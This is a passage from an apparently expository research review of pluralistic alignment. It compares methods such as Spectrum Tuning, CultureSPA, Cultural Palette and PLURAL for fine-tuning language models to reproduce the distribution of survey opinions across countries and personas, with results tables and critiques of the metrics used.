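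Sorensen and colleagues applied the method to the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the resulting models with the original base models and the developers' instruction-tuned versions on seven datasets whose sources were not in the training data. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distribution, averaged over the three model families.

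| Held-out dataset | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in many countries | 0.097 | 0.236 | 0.086 |
| Positions in a study of public deliberation | 0.143 | 0.371 | 0.141 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.102 | 0.294 | 0.082 |
| Film reviews | 0.032 | 0.114 | 0.032 |
| Interest in particular books | 0.071 | 0.306 | 0.056 |
| Guesses about number patterns | 0.051 | 0.121 | 0.053 |
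| Random draws from an urn | 0.085 | 0.156 | 0.035 |

On average, the instruction-tuned models were further from the target than the base models on every dataset. This also held within each family, except that instruction-tuned Llama did better than base Llama on the urn. The gaps were large, and on opinions in many countries the average divergence more than doubled. These figures come from the probabilities of the answer options, so they describe what repeated sampling would produce. An instruction-tuned model might do much better if asked to state the percentages, as GPT-4 did in the work of Meister and colleagues.

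Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of the 21 model-dataset pairs, matched it in 10 and did worse in 1. Sorensen and colleagues believe it is the first method to beat base models at this on unseen datasets. But about half of the average improvement comes from the urn task, which doesn't involve opinions. On the two datasets closest to political disagreement, the divergence fell from 0.097 to 0.086 and from 0.143 to 0.141. So most of the method's advantage over ordinary instruction tuning comes from preserving the base model's existing spread of answers.

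Spectrum Tuning has a practical advantage over base models because it makes valid answers much more likely. Base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, while Spectrum Tuning raised that share above 90 percent, close to the level of the instruction-tuned models. The figures above don't reflect this difference because they exclude invalid answers.

The experiments on individuals gave similar results. In one test, the models were given a WVS respondent's earlier answers and predicted the next one. Accuracy changed little with training: Gemma was right 42.1 percent of the time as a base model, 40.4 percent after instruction tuning and 42.6 percent after Spectrum Tuning. But the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 1.5 percentage points for the base model, 22.3 after instruction tuning and 0.6 after Spectrum Tuning. An overconfident model gives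 one answer nearly every time, even when its evidence about the person is weak.

### Which part of the method matters

Sorensen and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method to see what each contributed. In the next table, the divergence is the average over the same seven datasets. The other columns come from 22 tasks with many correct answers and count the different correct answers a model gave in 100 attempts.

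| Version | Divergence | Different correct answers, description only | Different correct answers, three examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.069 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Trained on the first answer only | 0.067 | 37.9 | 33.0 |
| Trained on the last answer only | 0.103 | 17.1 | 35.4 |
| Trained on all text, including questions | 0.075 | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| A tenth of the data | 0.086 | 21.8 | 35.5 |
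| The same small amount of data, from ordinary skill tests | 0.111 | 12.7 | 21.2 |
| Started from the instruction-tuned model | 0.069 | 33.4 | 42.0 |
| Base model, no further training | 0.083 | 5.8 | 37.2 |
| Instruction-tuned model, no further training | 0.228 | 11.7 | 21.5 |

Training on only the first answer matched the target distributions as well as the full method. This version is close to plain SFT, with one description, one question and one answer, so distributional pluralism doesn't seem to require long sequences of answers. Sequences help when the model has to work out from examples what kind of source it is imitating. Training on only the last answer gave worse results than the base model without fine-tuning, probably because the model never had to predict an answer from the description alone.

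The choice of data made a larger difference than most of the changes to the format. Training on a tenth of the data gave a divergence of 0.086, about the same as the base model's. Training on the same amount of data from tests of knowledge and skill raised it to 0.111. So even in this format, training on questions with one right answer moved the model away from human distributions.

The method also worked on an instruction-tuned model, reducing the divergence from 0.228 to 0.069. Skobelev and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models, and Suh and colleagues got good results from one. All three studies suggest that instruction tuning hides or distorts a model's spread of answers, and that suitable data can repair this. None of them tested the opposite order, training on varied answers first and then turning the model into an assistant.

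Sorensen and colleagues tested models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and their method doesn't produce a chat assistant. It trains models to match any description they receive, whatever its content, so a developer would have to add safeguards.

### Preference training on different people's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, studied what a model retains when it is trained on people's ratings of responses. In the United States and Germany, 1,095 people each rated five responses to prompts about gender, scoring each response from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The responses came from a model without safety training, so that some would be offensive. Across the 1,761 responses, raters disagreed roughly 85 percent of the time.

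Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated the responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train separate models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven starting models. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, but training on women's rather than men's toxicity ratings made no measurable difference to emotional awareness. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on White and Black raters'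 ratings was similar.

The choice of raters has a small but detectable effect on the model, and this effect can run opposite to the raters' own scores. Conservative and Black participants rated responses higher for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. This may be because raters who find most responses acceptable leave less for training to correct.

The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect.

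| How the training data combined raters' toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity score after training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged them | −0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Took one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses it, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many ratings to learn from as taking one per response, and requiring full agreement throws away most of the responses. Averaging erases the disagreement about a response, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. All five results could be explained if training benefits from more ratings and from information about how strongly people feel. The comparison of rating scales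 is consistent with this, since the reduction was 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three, and 0.198 with a yes-or-no scale that dropped neutral ratings.

They also compared DPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several sampled responses to the same prompt against one another. With both goals in the training data, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. These reductions show how strongly each method changed the model, but they don't show which method preserves more views.

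None of these results measures how much a model's answers vary. Ali and colleagues generated responses at temperature 0, where a model normally gives the same response every time, and had GPT-4o-mini score them for toxicity and emotional awareness. A model that had lost every minority view could score as well as one that had kept them all. The researchers also did not ask women whether the model trained on women's ratings suited them better, which a test of steerable pluralism would require.

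### From single letters to longer answers

The survey experiments evaluate models on multiple-choice answers, which makes the distributions easy to compare. But most people who ask a model who should care for elderly parents will want an argument, and a model that picks "the state" 20 percent of the time on a survey might still give everyone the same cautious written answer.

Skobelev and colleagues tested longer output by fine-tuning the same four models on people's correct Python solutions to programming-contest problems, then having each model write 32 programs per problem. They scored how similar pairs of programs were in structure, ignoring comments and variable names, rather than looking for exact matches. Before training, the two Gemma models were too uniform, with median collision ratios of 1.04 and 1.64, and the two Qwen models were too varied, at 0.74 and 0.84. After training, all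 four medians were between 0.92 and 1.00.

This is good evidence that SFT can correct the spread of longer answers by either widening or narrowing it. However, the comparison leaves out programs with invalid syntax, and before training, only 13.5 percent of one model's programs were valid. Variety in programs is also only a rough guide to variety in opinion, because all correct solutions to a problem give the same answer.

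Sorensen and colleagues tested their Spectrum Tuning version of Gemma on 200 open-ended chat prompts and had people judge whether each response was acceptable. On one set of 100 prompts, it gave more responses that were both distinct and acceptable than either the base or the instruction-tuned model. On the other set, it did about as well as the base model, and both did better than the instruction-tuned one. The Spectrum Tuning model often failed to follow specific instructions, such as a limit of five words. Responses can also be distinct without disagreeing.

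The survey results also depend on having real respondents, which persona data lacks. Pollsters recruited these respondents, so the training answers had roughly the proportions found among people, and respondents with the same description disagreed with one another as often as such people do. None of these experiments repeated the training with invented respondents. They show that SFT on enough real short answers can reproduce their distribution.

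## Fine-tuning one model on synthetic answers for many personas

When the respondents are invented, a language model writes every training answer, and the developer usually trains one model on all the personas together. An ideal learner would learn how each persona answers, provided the prompt includes the persona, but a real model could take a shortcut and learn one answer per question that roughly suits everyone.

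### CultureSPA

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, ran an early and direct test of this, called CultureSPA. Each persona was just a person from one of 18 countries, with no age, job or history. The model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, learned from its own answers:

1. A language model wrote 13,000 new questions in the style of 260 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS), 1,000 for each of the survey's 13 topics. Filtering removed 153.
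2. Llama answered each question once with no persona and once as a person from each country.
3. Xu and colleagues kept a country's answer only if it differed from the answer with no persona. This left 62,127 of about 231,000 answers, or 27 percent.
4. They trained one model on all of these, with the country in the prompt.

Specifying a country changed Llama's answers most often on religion, security, corruption and the economy. Specifying the United States made the least difference, which suggests that Llama's default answers were already close to those it gives for Americans.

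To test the trained model, they asked it the original 260 questions as a person from each country. For question *i*, let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the country's most common answer, *r<sub>i</sub>* the model's answer, both as option numbers, and *d*<sub>max</sub> the largest possible distance. The alignment score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - r_i)^2}}{d_{\max}}\right).$$

The table gives the average over the 18 countries. The cross-culture prompt also includes an instruction to consider how the country relates to other cultures. Xu and colleagues trained a second model on 77,086 answers that Llama generated with this prompt.

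| Prompt during the test | Untrained model | CultureSPA | CultureSPA, cross-culture training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain country prompt | 66.22 | 67.29 | 68.01 |
| Cross-culture prompt | 67.50 | 67.77 | 67.65 |
| Plain, with five real survey answers | 67.33 | 68.45 | 68.26 |
| Cross-culture, with five real survey answers | 67.66 | 69.11 | 68.96 |

Training helped slightly with every prompt. With the plain prompt, it reduced the distance from the countries' majority answers by about 3 percent, or 5 percent with the cross-culture data. Changing the prompt without any training raised the score to 67.50, slightly more than the basic training did (67.29). The highest score, 69.11, also depended on including real answers from the target country in the prompt as examples. Training on about four times as much synthetic data raised the plain-prompt score only to 67.53.

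The gains were also uneven across countries: with the plain prompt, scores rose for 14 and fell for Germany, China, Ethiopia and New Zealand. Xu and colleagues describe the improvements as more stable for underrepresented cultures, particularly African ones. But with the basic training, the four African countries gained an average of 0.98 points, slightly less than the overall average of 1.07. With the cross-culture data, they gained an average of 2.83 points, compared with 1.79 overall.

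### Whether the countries merged

The alignment score is a poor test for averaging because a model can raise its score by learning to give middle answers. Suppose a country's majority answer is 1 on one five-point question and 5 on another. A model that answers 1 to both gets one exactly right and scores 29, while a model that answers 3 to both gets neither right but scores 50, because squaring the errors makes one large miss count more than two moderate ones.

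Xu and colleagues' comparison of the countries with one another is better evidence. The countries' majority answers in the WVS fall into two clusters, one for the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Australia and New Zealand, and one for the other eleven countries. Xu and colleagues calculated how similar the model's answers were for every pair of countries and correlated these similarities with those in the survey. The untrained model separated the two clusters less clearly because it gave similar answers for some countries that have little in common. CultureSPA's pattern was closer to the survey's.

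If training had pushed the model's answers for every country towards one compromise, the clusters would have faded. This result is evidence against averaging between countries, at least when the prompt names a country. But a model that had only learned to separate the two clusters could also match much of the pattern, so the result doesn't show that the model can tell Kenya from Thailand.

The choice of training answers helps explain why the countries remained distinct. Xu and colleagues trained two more models on equally large sets of answers, one chosen at random and one containing only answers that the country had not changed. Random answers improved alignment, but less than answers that the country had changed did. Unchanged answers improved alignment for a few countries that the model already matched well, such as Canada, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, but substantially reduced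 it for countries in Asia and Africa.

They suggest that an answer the model gives regardless of country is more likely to be biased. Another, simpler explanation is that an unchanged answer is the model's default answer with a country's name attached, so training on thousands of them teaches the model to ignore the name. Training on changed answers teaches it to use the name. The model already gave the changed answers when prompted with the country, so any improvement on the survey must come from it responding more strongly to the country on other questions.

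This selection could lead the model to predict disagreements that don't exist. If Nigerians and Americans agree on something, and the model's default answer is right for both, the filter removes that question from Nigeria's training data. The model is then trained on Nigerians' answers only where they differ from its default. Testing questions on which groups barely differ, as Wu and Bodhwani recommend, could reveal this problem, which an average over all 260 questions could hide.

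### One joint model or several

Xu and colleagues found that, with all the data, a joint model scored higher than 18 separate models, one per country (67.29 versus an average of 66.75). This is the opposite of what we would expect if personas interfered with one another during training. With a fifth of the data, the separate models did better than the joint model (66.19 versus 65.52), but both scored slightly below the untrained model's 66.22.

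Xu and colleagues suggest that training on many cultures together helps the model learn how they relate. The amount of data could also explain the result. The separate models were trained on about 3,450 examples each on average, while the joint model was trained on all 62,127. Much of what a model can learn from those examples, such as the answer format and the importance of the country's name, is the same for every country. The joint model's half-point advantage is at least evidence that interference was not severe.

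Two other projects found that separate models did better. *CultureLLM* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for nine cultures defined by language, using real answers to 50 WVS questions that GPT-4 reworded to produce more examples. It tested the models mostly on tasks such as detecting hate speech and offensive language, so the results are only weak evidence of how well the models represent opinions.

In *Cultural Palette*, Yuan, Di and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer 7,805 questions from PRISM once for each of five continents, which produced 39,025 answers. They also had it criticise and revise its answers to bring out differences between the continents. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the results and compared its answer distributions for 18 countries with those in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results. They scored the similarity as 100 times one minus the Jensen-Shannon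 divergence.

| Project | Training data | One joint model | Separate models | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureSPA | The model's own answers for 18 countries | 67.29 | 66.75 | Closeness to each country's majority answer |
| Cultural Palette | GPT-4o's answers for 5 continents | 67.37 | 72.94 | Closeness to each country's answer distribution |
| CultureLLM | Real answers for 9 cultures, with reworded questions | Over 4% better than GPT-3.5 | 8.1% better than GPT-3.5 | Mostly detection of harmful language |

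In Cultural Palette, the separate models were scored by sending each question to the most suitable continent's model. Their lead of 5.6 points is much larger than any difference in CultureSPA, but the training method may be responsible. Yuan and colleagues used ORPO, a form of preference training that includes an SFT term but, unlike plain SFT, also marks some answers as worse. For each question, they marked a continent's own answer as better than each of the other four continents' answers. The African answer is the better one when the prompt names Africa and the worse one when it names Asia. A joint model has to raise or lower the probability of the same text depending on one word in the prompt, while a separate model always moves it in the same direction.

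Yuan and colleagues also tried merging models after training them separately. Their preferred method keeps part of each continent's model intact and weights the parts according to the prompt. In their full system, which scored 75.90, the five continental models each draft an answer and the merged model turns the drafts into a final one. Without the drafts, the score fell to 71.85, which is still 4.5 points above the joint model and almost the same as GPT-4o's 71.88. Keeping some parameters separate may therefore offer much of the benefit of separate models, although the score without drafts was only about 62 for Britain and 60 for Zimbabwe.

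These scores call for caution because a model can score well even when its probabilities don't reflect which answers are popular. Modular Pluralism, a rival system, scored 73.82 even though its probabilities had almost no correlation with the survey's (−0.04). The full Cultural Palette system scored only two points more, with a correlation of 0.56. Differences in how evenly the joint and separate models spread their probabilities could likewise explain part of the gap between them.

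### One answer for a whole country

CultureSPA's training data contains at most one answer per country for each question. A model that learned this data perfectly would give that answer every time, so it could be steered between countries but would show no variation within any of them. In a similar test with real data, Suh and colleagues trained on only each group's most common answer, which removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

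The alignment score can't detect this because it compares the model with each country's majority answer. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, calculated that always giving a country's most common answer to each of six WVS questions would match 63.2 percent of individual respondents across 12 countries. The best of the 16 models in the comparison matched 57.9 percent. A model that always gave the most common answer would therefore do better than all of them, even though its answers would not vary within a country.

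More detailed personas could restore some variety, since a farmer and a lawyer from the same country might answer differently, but models tie opinions too tightly to a persona's description, and not only to its political party. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave two models the attributes of 14,000 real respondents from 28 European countries and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. It also estimated the average answer of people with each set of attributes. Real answers correlated at 0.44 with that average, compared with 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini's. The synthetic answers also varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people's answers.

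Persona prompts can also reduce the variety of answers within groups. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares them with OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned on posts by real people from several demographic groups. In every group except political ones, persona prompts made answers less varied than the same model's answers without a persona, while OpinionGPT made them more varied. Answers for political groups varied too little with every method. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that answers to country prompts, the kind CultureSPA uses, vary much less than people's answers and still lean towards Western views.

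### A case where the countries did merge

In CultureSPA, the model's answers for different countries stayed distinct, but training with the persona in the prompt doesn't always have this result. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) trained six instruction-tuned models on real WVS answers from 14 countries, with 20 respondents per country. Each prompt gave the respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Xu also led CultureSPA, which used one of the same models, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

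Training brought every model's answers closer to those of real respondents, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but it also made personas from different countries answer almost identically. Zhang and colleagues measured the average difference between such personas' answers on a scale from 0 to 100, where real people score 37.9. The models scored 17.5 to 31.2 before training and 3.9 to 10.0 afterwards. When they left the United States and Australia out of the training data, Gemma 2's score fell to 0.5.

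Some of the models behaved like the blending model. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of the real respondents chose "trust somewhat". After training, nearly every model answered "do not trust very much" for every persona. This is the next option on the scale, so it is close to the common answers, though it isn't the most common one. On questions whose options have no order, the models tended to give one or two popular answers.

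In most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons most active on the survey questions before training were still among the most active afterwards. They interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a narrow part of the network, but they do not claim to have proved the cause. A hard limit on what a model can represent seems unlikely, because Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2 7B kept six education groups in the right order.

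Another possible explanation is that synthetic answers exaggerate the differences between personas, which makes the personas easier to keep apart. CultureSPA's filter keeps only answers that the country changed. Real people from the same country disagree so much that their country and a few demographic facts are weak predictors of one person's answer. A model trained on only 20 respondents per country can reduce its errors quickly by learning each question's most popular answer, and may learn little about the countries.

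The way Zhang and colleagues measured variety may also have contributed. They counted the answers the models gave, which would hide much of the variety if the temperature was low. Skobelev and colleagues, who found realistic variety after similar training, instead used the models' probabilities for each option.

### New personas and new questions

Developers can't train on every persona a user might request, so a steerable model has to generalise to new ones. CultureSPA doesn't test this, because Xu and colleagues used the same 18 countries for training and testing. They also used the test questions as examples for writing the training questions, although the training data contained no survey answers.

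*Polypersona* has many more personas but doesn't measure their opinions. It uses 3,568 simulated answers from 433 personas to 82 questions on subjects such as health, finance and social issues. The researchers trained several small models on 80 percent of the answers and tested them on 10 percent. They balanced the split across subjects and question types, but they don't say that the test personas were absent from the training data. Each persona gave about eight answers on average, so a random split would put most of the test personas in the training data.

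The main scores measure how closely the model's text matches the simulated answer. One of them, ROUGE-1, counts shared words, and the best model scored 0.429. Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two answers express the same opinion. "The state should pay for care" and "The state should not pay for care" would score 0.92, while "The state should pay for care" and "Taxes ought to cover nursing" would score 0. Even a perfect score would only show that the model had reproduced another model's simulation of each persona's answers. *Polypersona* therefore provides no evidence of any of the three kinds of pluralism.

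Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, come closer to testing new personas. They had Llama 3.1 70B play pairs of characters in everyday situations in Britain, China, Germany, Japan or Mexico. Each character had a name, age, gender, occupation and private goal. The model also labelled each turn with the speaker's intent, including any social expectation behind it, such as showing humility towards someone of higher status in China. They then trained smaller models on the conversations and intents.

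The test used new people and a different kind of task. For each country, the trained models answered 44 WVS questions about social values in the role of each of 1,000 real respondents, given that person's demographic details. The next table shows how closely Llama 3.1 8B matched each country's answer distribution (lower KL divergence is better) and how often it matched the individual respondent's answer.

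| Training | KL divergence | Individual answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.590 | 32.9% |
| Conversations about mathematics | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Role-played conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Intents only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Role-played conversations and intents | 0.511 | 39.7% |

Role-play can therefore shift a model's survey answers towards those of people whose profiles it has never seen, even though no conversation contained a survey question. Mathematics conversations produced about a fifth of the full improvement in KL divergence, so part of that improvement may come from fine-tuning of any kind. Of the other six models, five improved less, by 0.005 to 0.043, and Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych didn't measure whether the answers within each country became more or less varied.

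Cultural Palette tests a different kind of generalisation, from continents in training to countries in the test. The joint model scored 67.37, while the untrained model scored 66.43 when instructed to reflect diverse values. Scores rose by an average of 3.9 points for the four European countries, which account for over 90 percent of the overall gain, but fell by an average of 0.7 points for the four African countries. This may be because an answer written for a whole continent is a poor guide to Kenya or Ethiopia. The two models' prompts also differed, so training may not be responsible for all of the change.

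Fine-tuning on real survey data seems to carry over to new groups. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on countries' survey results reduced error even for countries and questions outside the training data. Ziaei used SFT to train Qwen 3.5 9B on real WVS answers, with a persona of about 60 words for each respondent. On six new questions, the model went from matching 38.4 percent of individual answers to matching 52.9 percent, but the standard deviation of its answers fell from 73 to 68 percent of the standard deviation of people's answers.

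One of those six questions was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ziaei's most accurate model, a 70-billion-parameter one trained on real answers with DPO, answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries. Respondents' average answer was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. A developer may well want 1 as the default answer, but it is inaccurate for the many respondents who chose a higher number. GPT-4o, without any survey training, also answered 1 for everyone, so if a developer used it to write persona data on this question, every persona would give the same answer.

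## Preference training on synthetic pairs for many personas

SFT on persona data needs only one answer per persona and question. Preference training also needs a worse answer, and when the personas are invented, a language model has to write both answers and decide which one the persona would prefer. The worse answer matters because training moves the model away from it.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built an early large collection of synthetic preference pairs in *PERSONA*. They sampled census records of individual Americans, had GPT-4 remove inconsistent combinations, and added personality scores, values and quirks to make 1,586 personas. They took 3,868 controversial questions from PRISM. GPT-4 answered each question without a persona, then rewrote its answer to reflect a persona's values. Each pair contains both answers, with the rewrite marked as better. The collection has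 317,200 pairs, 200 for each persona.

Every pair consists of a persona's answer and GPT-4's default answer, so the data contains no examples of one persona rejecting another's view. If a developer removed the personas and trained on these pairs, the clearest pattern in the data would be that the default answer is the rejected one.

Castricato and colleagues' main experiments tested role-play and did not train a model. Eighty people each chose between answers while imitating one of 20 personas, and GPT-4 did the same for those personas. Their agreement was mostly 0.6 to 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that GPT-4 and people interpret a description similarly, but nobody in the test was the person described. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, later pointed out that neither PERSONA nor PRISM had shown that training on its data personalises a model.

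### From survey answers to preference pairs

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained models on preference pairs based on real people's answers to the Integrated Values Survey. The survey combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. Of the survey's 59 groups of questions, they kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing.

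They produced the pairs as follows:

1. Give a language model one respondent's demographic details and their answers to one group of questions.
2. Ask it for five realistic dilemmas that this person might bring to an assistant. Each comes with a preferred response that fits the survey answers and a dispreferred one that argues for a different position.
3. Have a model expand both responses into fuller advice without changing the positions.

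Agarwal and colleagues sent each request to one of three models from different companies, chosen at random, with instructions to take sides. They report roughly 500,000 pairs, although five pairs for each respondent and question group would make 410,000.

In one example, a woman from a village in Matabeleland North asks what she should do if Zimbabwe calls on her to fight, since she has two children and is the family's only breadwinner. The user describes herself, so the prompt contains part of the persona. Two respondents who disagree about military service will usually produce different dilemmas, so the data contains few identical prompts with opposite rankings. But the model gets only the details in the dilemma, which may not explain why the person holds the view.

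Agarwal and colleagues read 50 pairs and judged that 98 percent were faithful to the respondent's answers, though some details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan. To see whether differences between countries had survived, they trained a simple classifier to guess the country of 500 respondents from five countries. For the synthetic data, they represented each respondent by the average difference in meaning between preferred and dispreferred responses. The classifier was right 89.4 percent of the time from the survey answers and 78.0 percent from the synthetic responses, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Some of the 78 percent may reflect what the writing models associate with a country, because they saw each respondent's demographic details as well as the answers.

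They also measured how far apart respondents from the same country were. Because the synthetic data and the survey use different units, they divided the distances in each dataset by that dataset's overall average. The pattern of distances in the synthetic data then differed from the survey's by only about 5 percent of the average distance. Because of this scaling, the check would not have detected whether the writing models had halved every difference between people.

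### What the country models learned

They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of five countries, on about 18,000 pairs per country. The test was based on a different survey, GLOBE, which scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness, using answers from about 17,300 middle managers. Each model responded to 100 dilemmas per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini scored the responses from 1 to 7. The error was the gap between the model's mean score and the country's GLOBE score on each dimension, averaged over the nine dimensions.

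Training reduced the error by between 15.7 percent (Japan) and 27.7 percent (India). Naming the country in the prompt reduced it by only 1.4 to 6.3 percent. Putting the country's actual GLOBE scores in the prompt often didn't help, even though the test compared the model with those same scores. Training barely changed the models on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that matching some countries on this dimension would conflict with the safety norms already in the model.

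People in three countries also chose which of two responses was more typical of their country's values, without knowing which model wrote each one. Of the 176 evaluators, 104 compared a country's model with the untrained one, and 72 compared it with a model trained on Community Alignment, a collection of real people's preferences.

| Probability of choosing the PLURAL model | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
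|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the untrained model | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Against the Community Alignment model | 0.62 | 0.52 | Not tested | 0.57 |

The results for Brazil and the overall result against Community Alignment were not statistically significant. The test also used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so people would probably notice less difference in ordinary use. And a response can be typical of a country while leaving out the views of everyone who disagrees with the majority. Such disagreement is common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) calculates that in 56.8 percent of the question-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, no answer has more than 60 percent support.

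### Personas compared with survey answers

For India, Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the survey was necessary. They searched PersonaHub for personas containing the text "india", found about 1,300, and used the same two writing stages to generate pairs from them. They then trained one model on 5,000 of these pairs and another on 5,000 random PLURAL pairs from India.

| Training data for India | Error | Reduction |
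|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| 5,000 pairs from PersonaHub personas | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| 5,000 pairs from survey answers | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| All the survey-based pairs for India | 0.943 | 27.7% |

With equal amounts of data, invented personas produced less than 40 percent of the improvement that survey answers did. This comparison is the most direct evidence on what persona data lacks, because both used the same writing models, two-stage prompt design, training method and test.

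Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the real survey answers, but the two datasets differed in other ways too. The survey respondents were a representative sample of Indians, while the personas were whichever ones PersonaHub contained. A search for "india" would also match "Indiana" unless the researchers excluded it. The survey's 41 groups of questions also made its pairs cover a wide range of values, whereas the PersonaHub pairs were generated without such a list. A cleaner test would keep the respondents' demographic details and the survey questions but have a model invent the answers. The comparison also covers only one country, with one reported result for each dataset.

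Other evidence suggests that the answers themselves may matter. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* prompted two chat models with the profiles of real Americans from the World Values Survey, and compared more than 70,000 of the models' answers with the respondents' own. Adding the profile gave no clear overall improvement and often made the match worse. The distortions were largest on a few questions and in underrepresented groups. If a model doesn't correctly infer a person's views from a description, then preference pairs written from that description will teach the wrong views.

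A developer may not need a human label for every preference pair. *Who Should We Listen to More?* trains with DPO on a mixture of human and AI-generated preference labels, and uses the human labels to estimate and correct the bias in the AI-generated ones. The correction left the average result about the same as using uncorrected AI labels, but improved results for the people the model served worst.

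### Why the country models ended up so close together

The five trained models differed from one another much less than the five countries do. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the average gap across the nine GLOBE scores for each pair of countries, then averaged over the pairs. The result was 0.494 for the real countries and 0.089 for the models, so the models kept about 18 percent of the variation between countries. With SFT on the preferred responses, they kept more.

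| Training method | Variation between countries kept |
|---|---|
| DPO, one pass through the data | 18% |
| SFT, one pass | 23% |
| SFT, two passes | 30% |

Each country had its own model, so this compression can't come from personas of different countries competing inside one model. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, trained each model on 14 countries together.

Too little training is one possible cause. All five models started from the same Llama model, and a second pass of SFT increased the variation kept by 7 percentage points, more than the 5-point difference between DPO and SFT after one pass. The SFT results support Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that the data doesn't impose the 18 percent limit. Training created only a small part of the differences it should have. This description is more accurate than their claim that post-training compresses diversity, because the models started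 out identical and had no differences to compress.

The data for each country pooled 100 people who disagreed with one another, and DPO exaggerates majorities, which could make the countries more alike or more different. For example, consider an ideal learner that starts from an even split and trains with the study's penalty weight (*β* = 0.1). If 60 percent of one country and 80 percent of another held a view, the learner would turn those figures into 98 and almost 100 percent, making the countries nearly identical. If the figures were 40 and 60 percent, they would become 2 and 98 percent. Pooling is therefore not a sufficient explanation without knowing how the countries' majorities compare.

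The measurement may also understate what the models learned. The 0.494 comes from managers' answers to a questionnaire, while the 0.089 comes from GPT-5 Mini's scores for advice about dilemmas. Both use a scale from 1 to 7, but nobody has shown that Indian and Japanese people's responses to these dilemmas would differ by 0.494. Even after full training, the India model's error was 0.943, almost twice the average gap between two real countries, which suggests that the two scales don't match well.

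Training brought the India model 0.361 closer to India's scores. That is about four times the average distance between two trained models, 0.089, so most of the movement was probably common to all five. By the triangle inequality, a model at that average distance from the India model would have an error of at most 1.032 for India, which is still 21 percent lower than the untrained model's error. Much of the improvement may come from something that all five datasets share, such as taking a firm side or giving more weight to family and hierarchy.

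Agarwal and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They tested other base models on Brazil because it is further from the global average than India is, so a model can't do well there just by moving towards that average. Two Qwen models improved by 6.7 and 6.0 percent. Testing every trained model against every country's scores would show how much each had learned about its own country, and evaluators could compare the India model with the Japan model instead of with an untrained one.

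These results don't measure the range of views within a country. The score for each dimension is an average over 100 dilemmas, with one response to each at temperature 0. A model whose responses score 2 half the time and 6 the other half gets the same average as one whose cautious responses all score 4. The error therefore can't show whether a model preserved the disagreement among its country's 100 respondents, adopted the majority view or blended their views.

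### Measuring disagreement within a country

An earlier experiment with smaller models did measure it. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took questions from GlobalOpinionQA and had GPT-3.5 reword them and write a response for each survey answer. They built preference pairs in which the preferred opinions appeared in the same proportions as in the country's survey, and drew the dispreferred ones at random.

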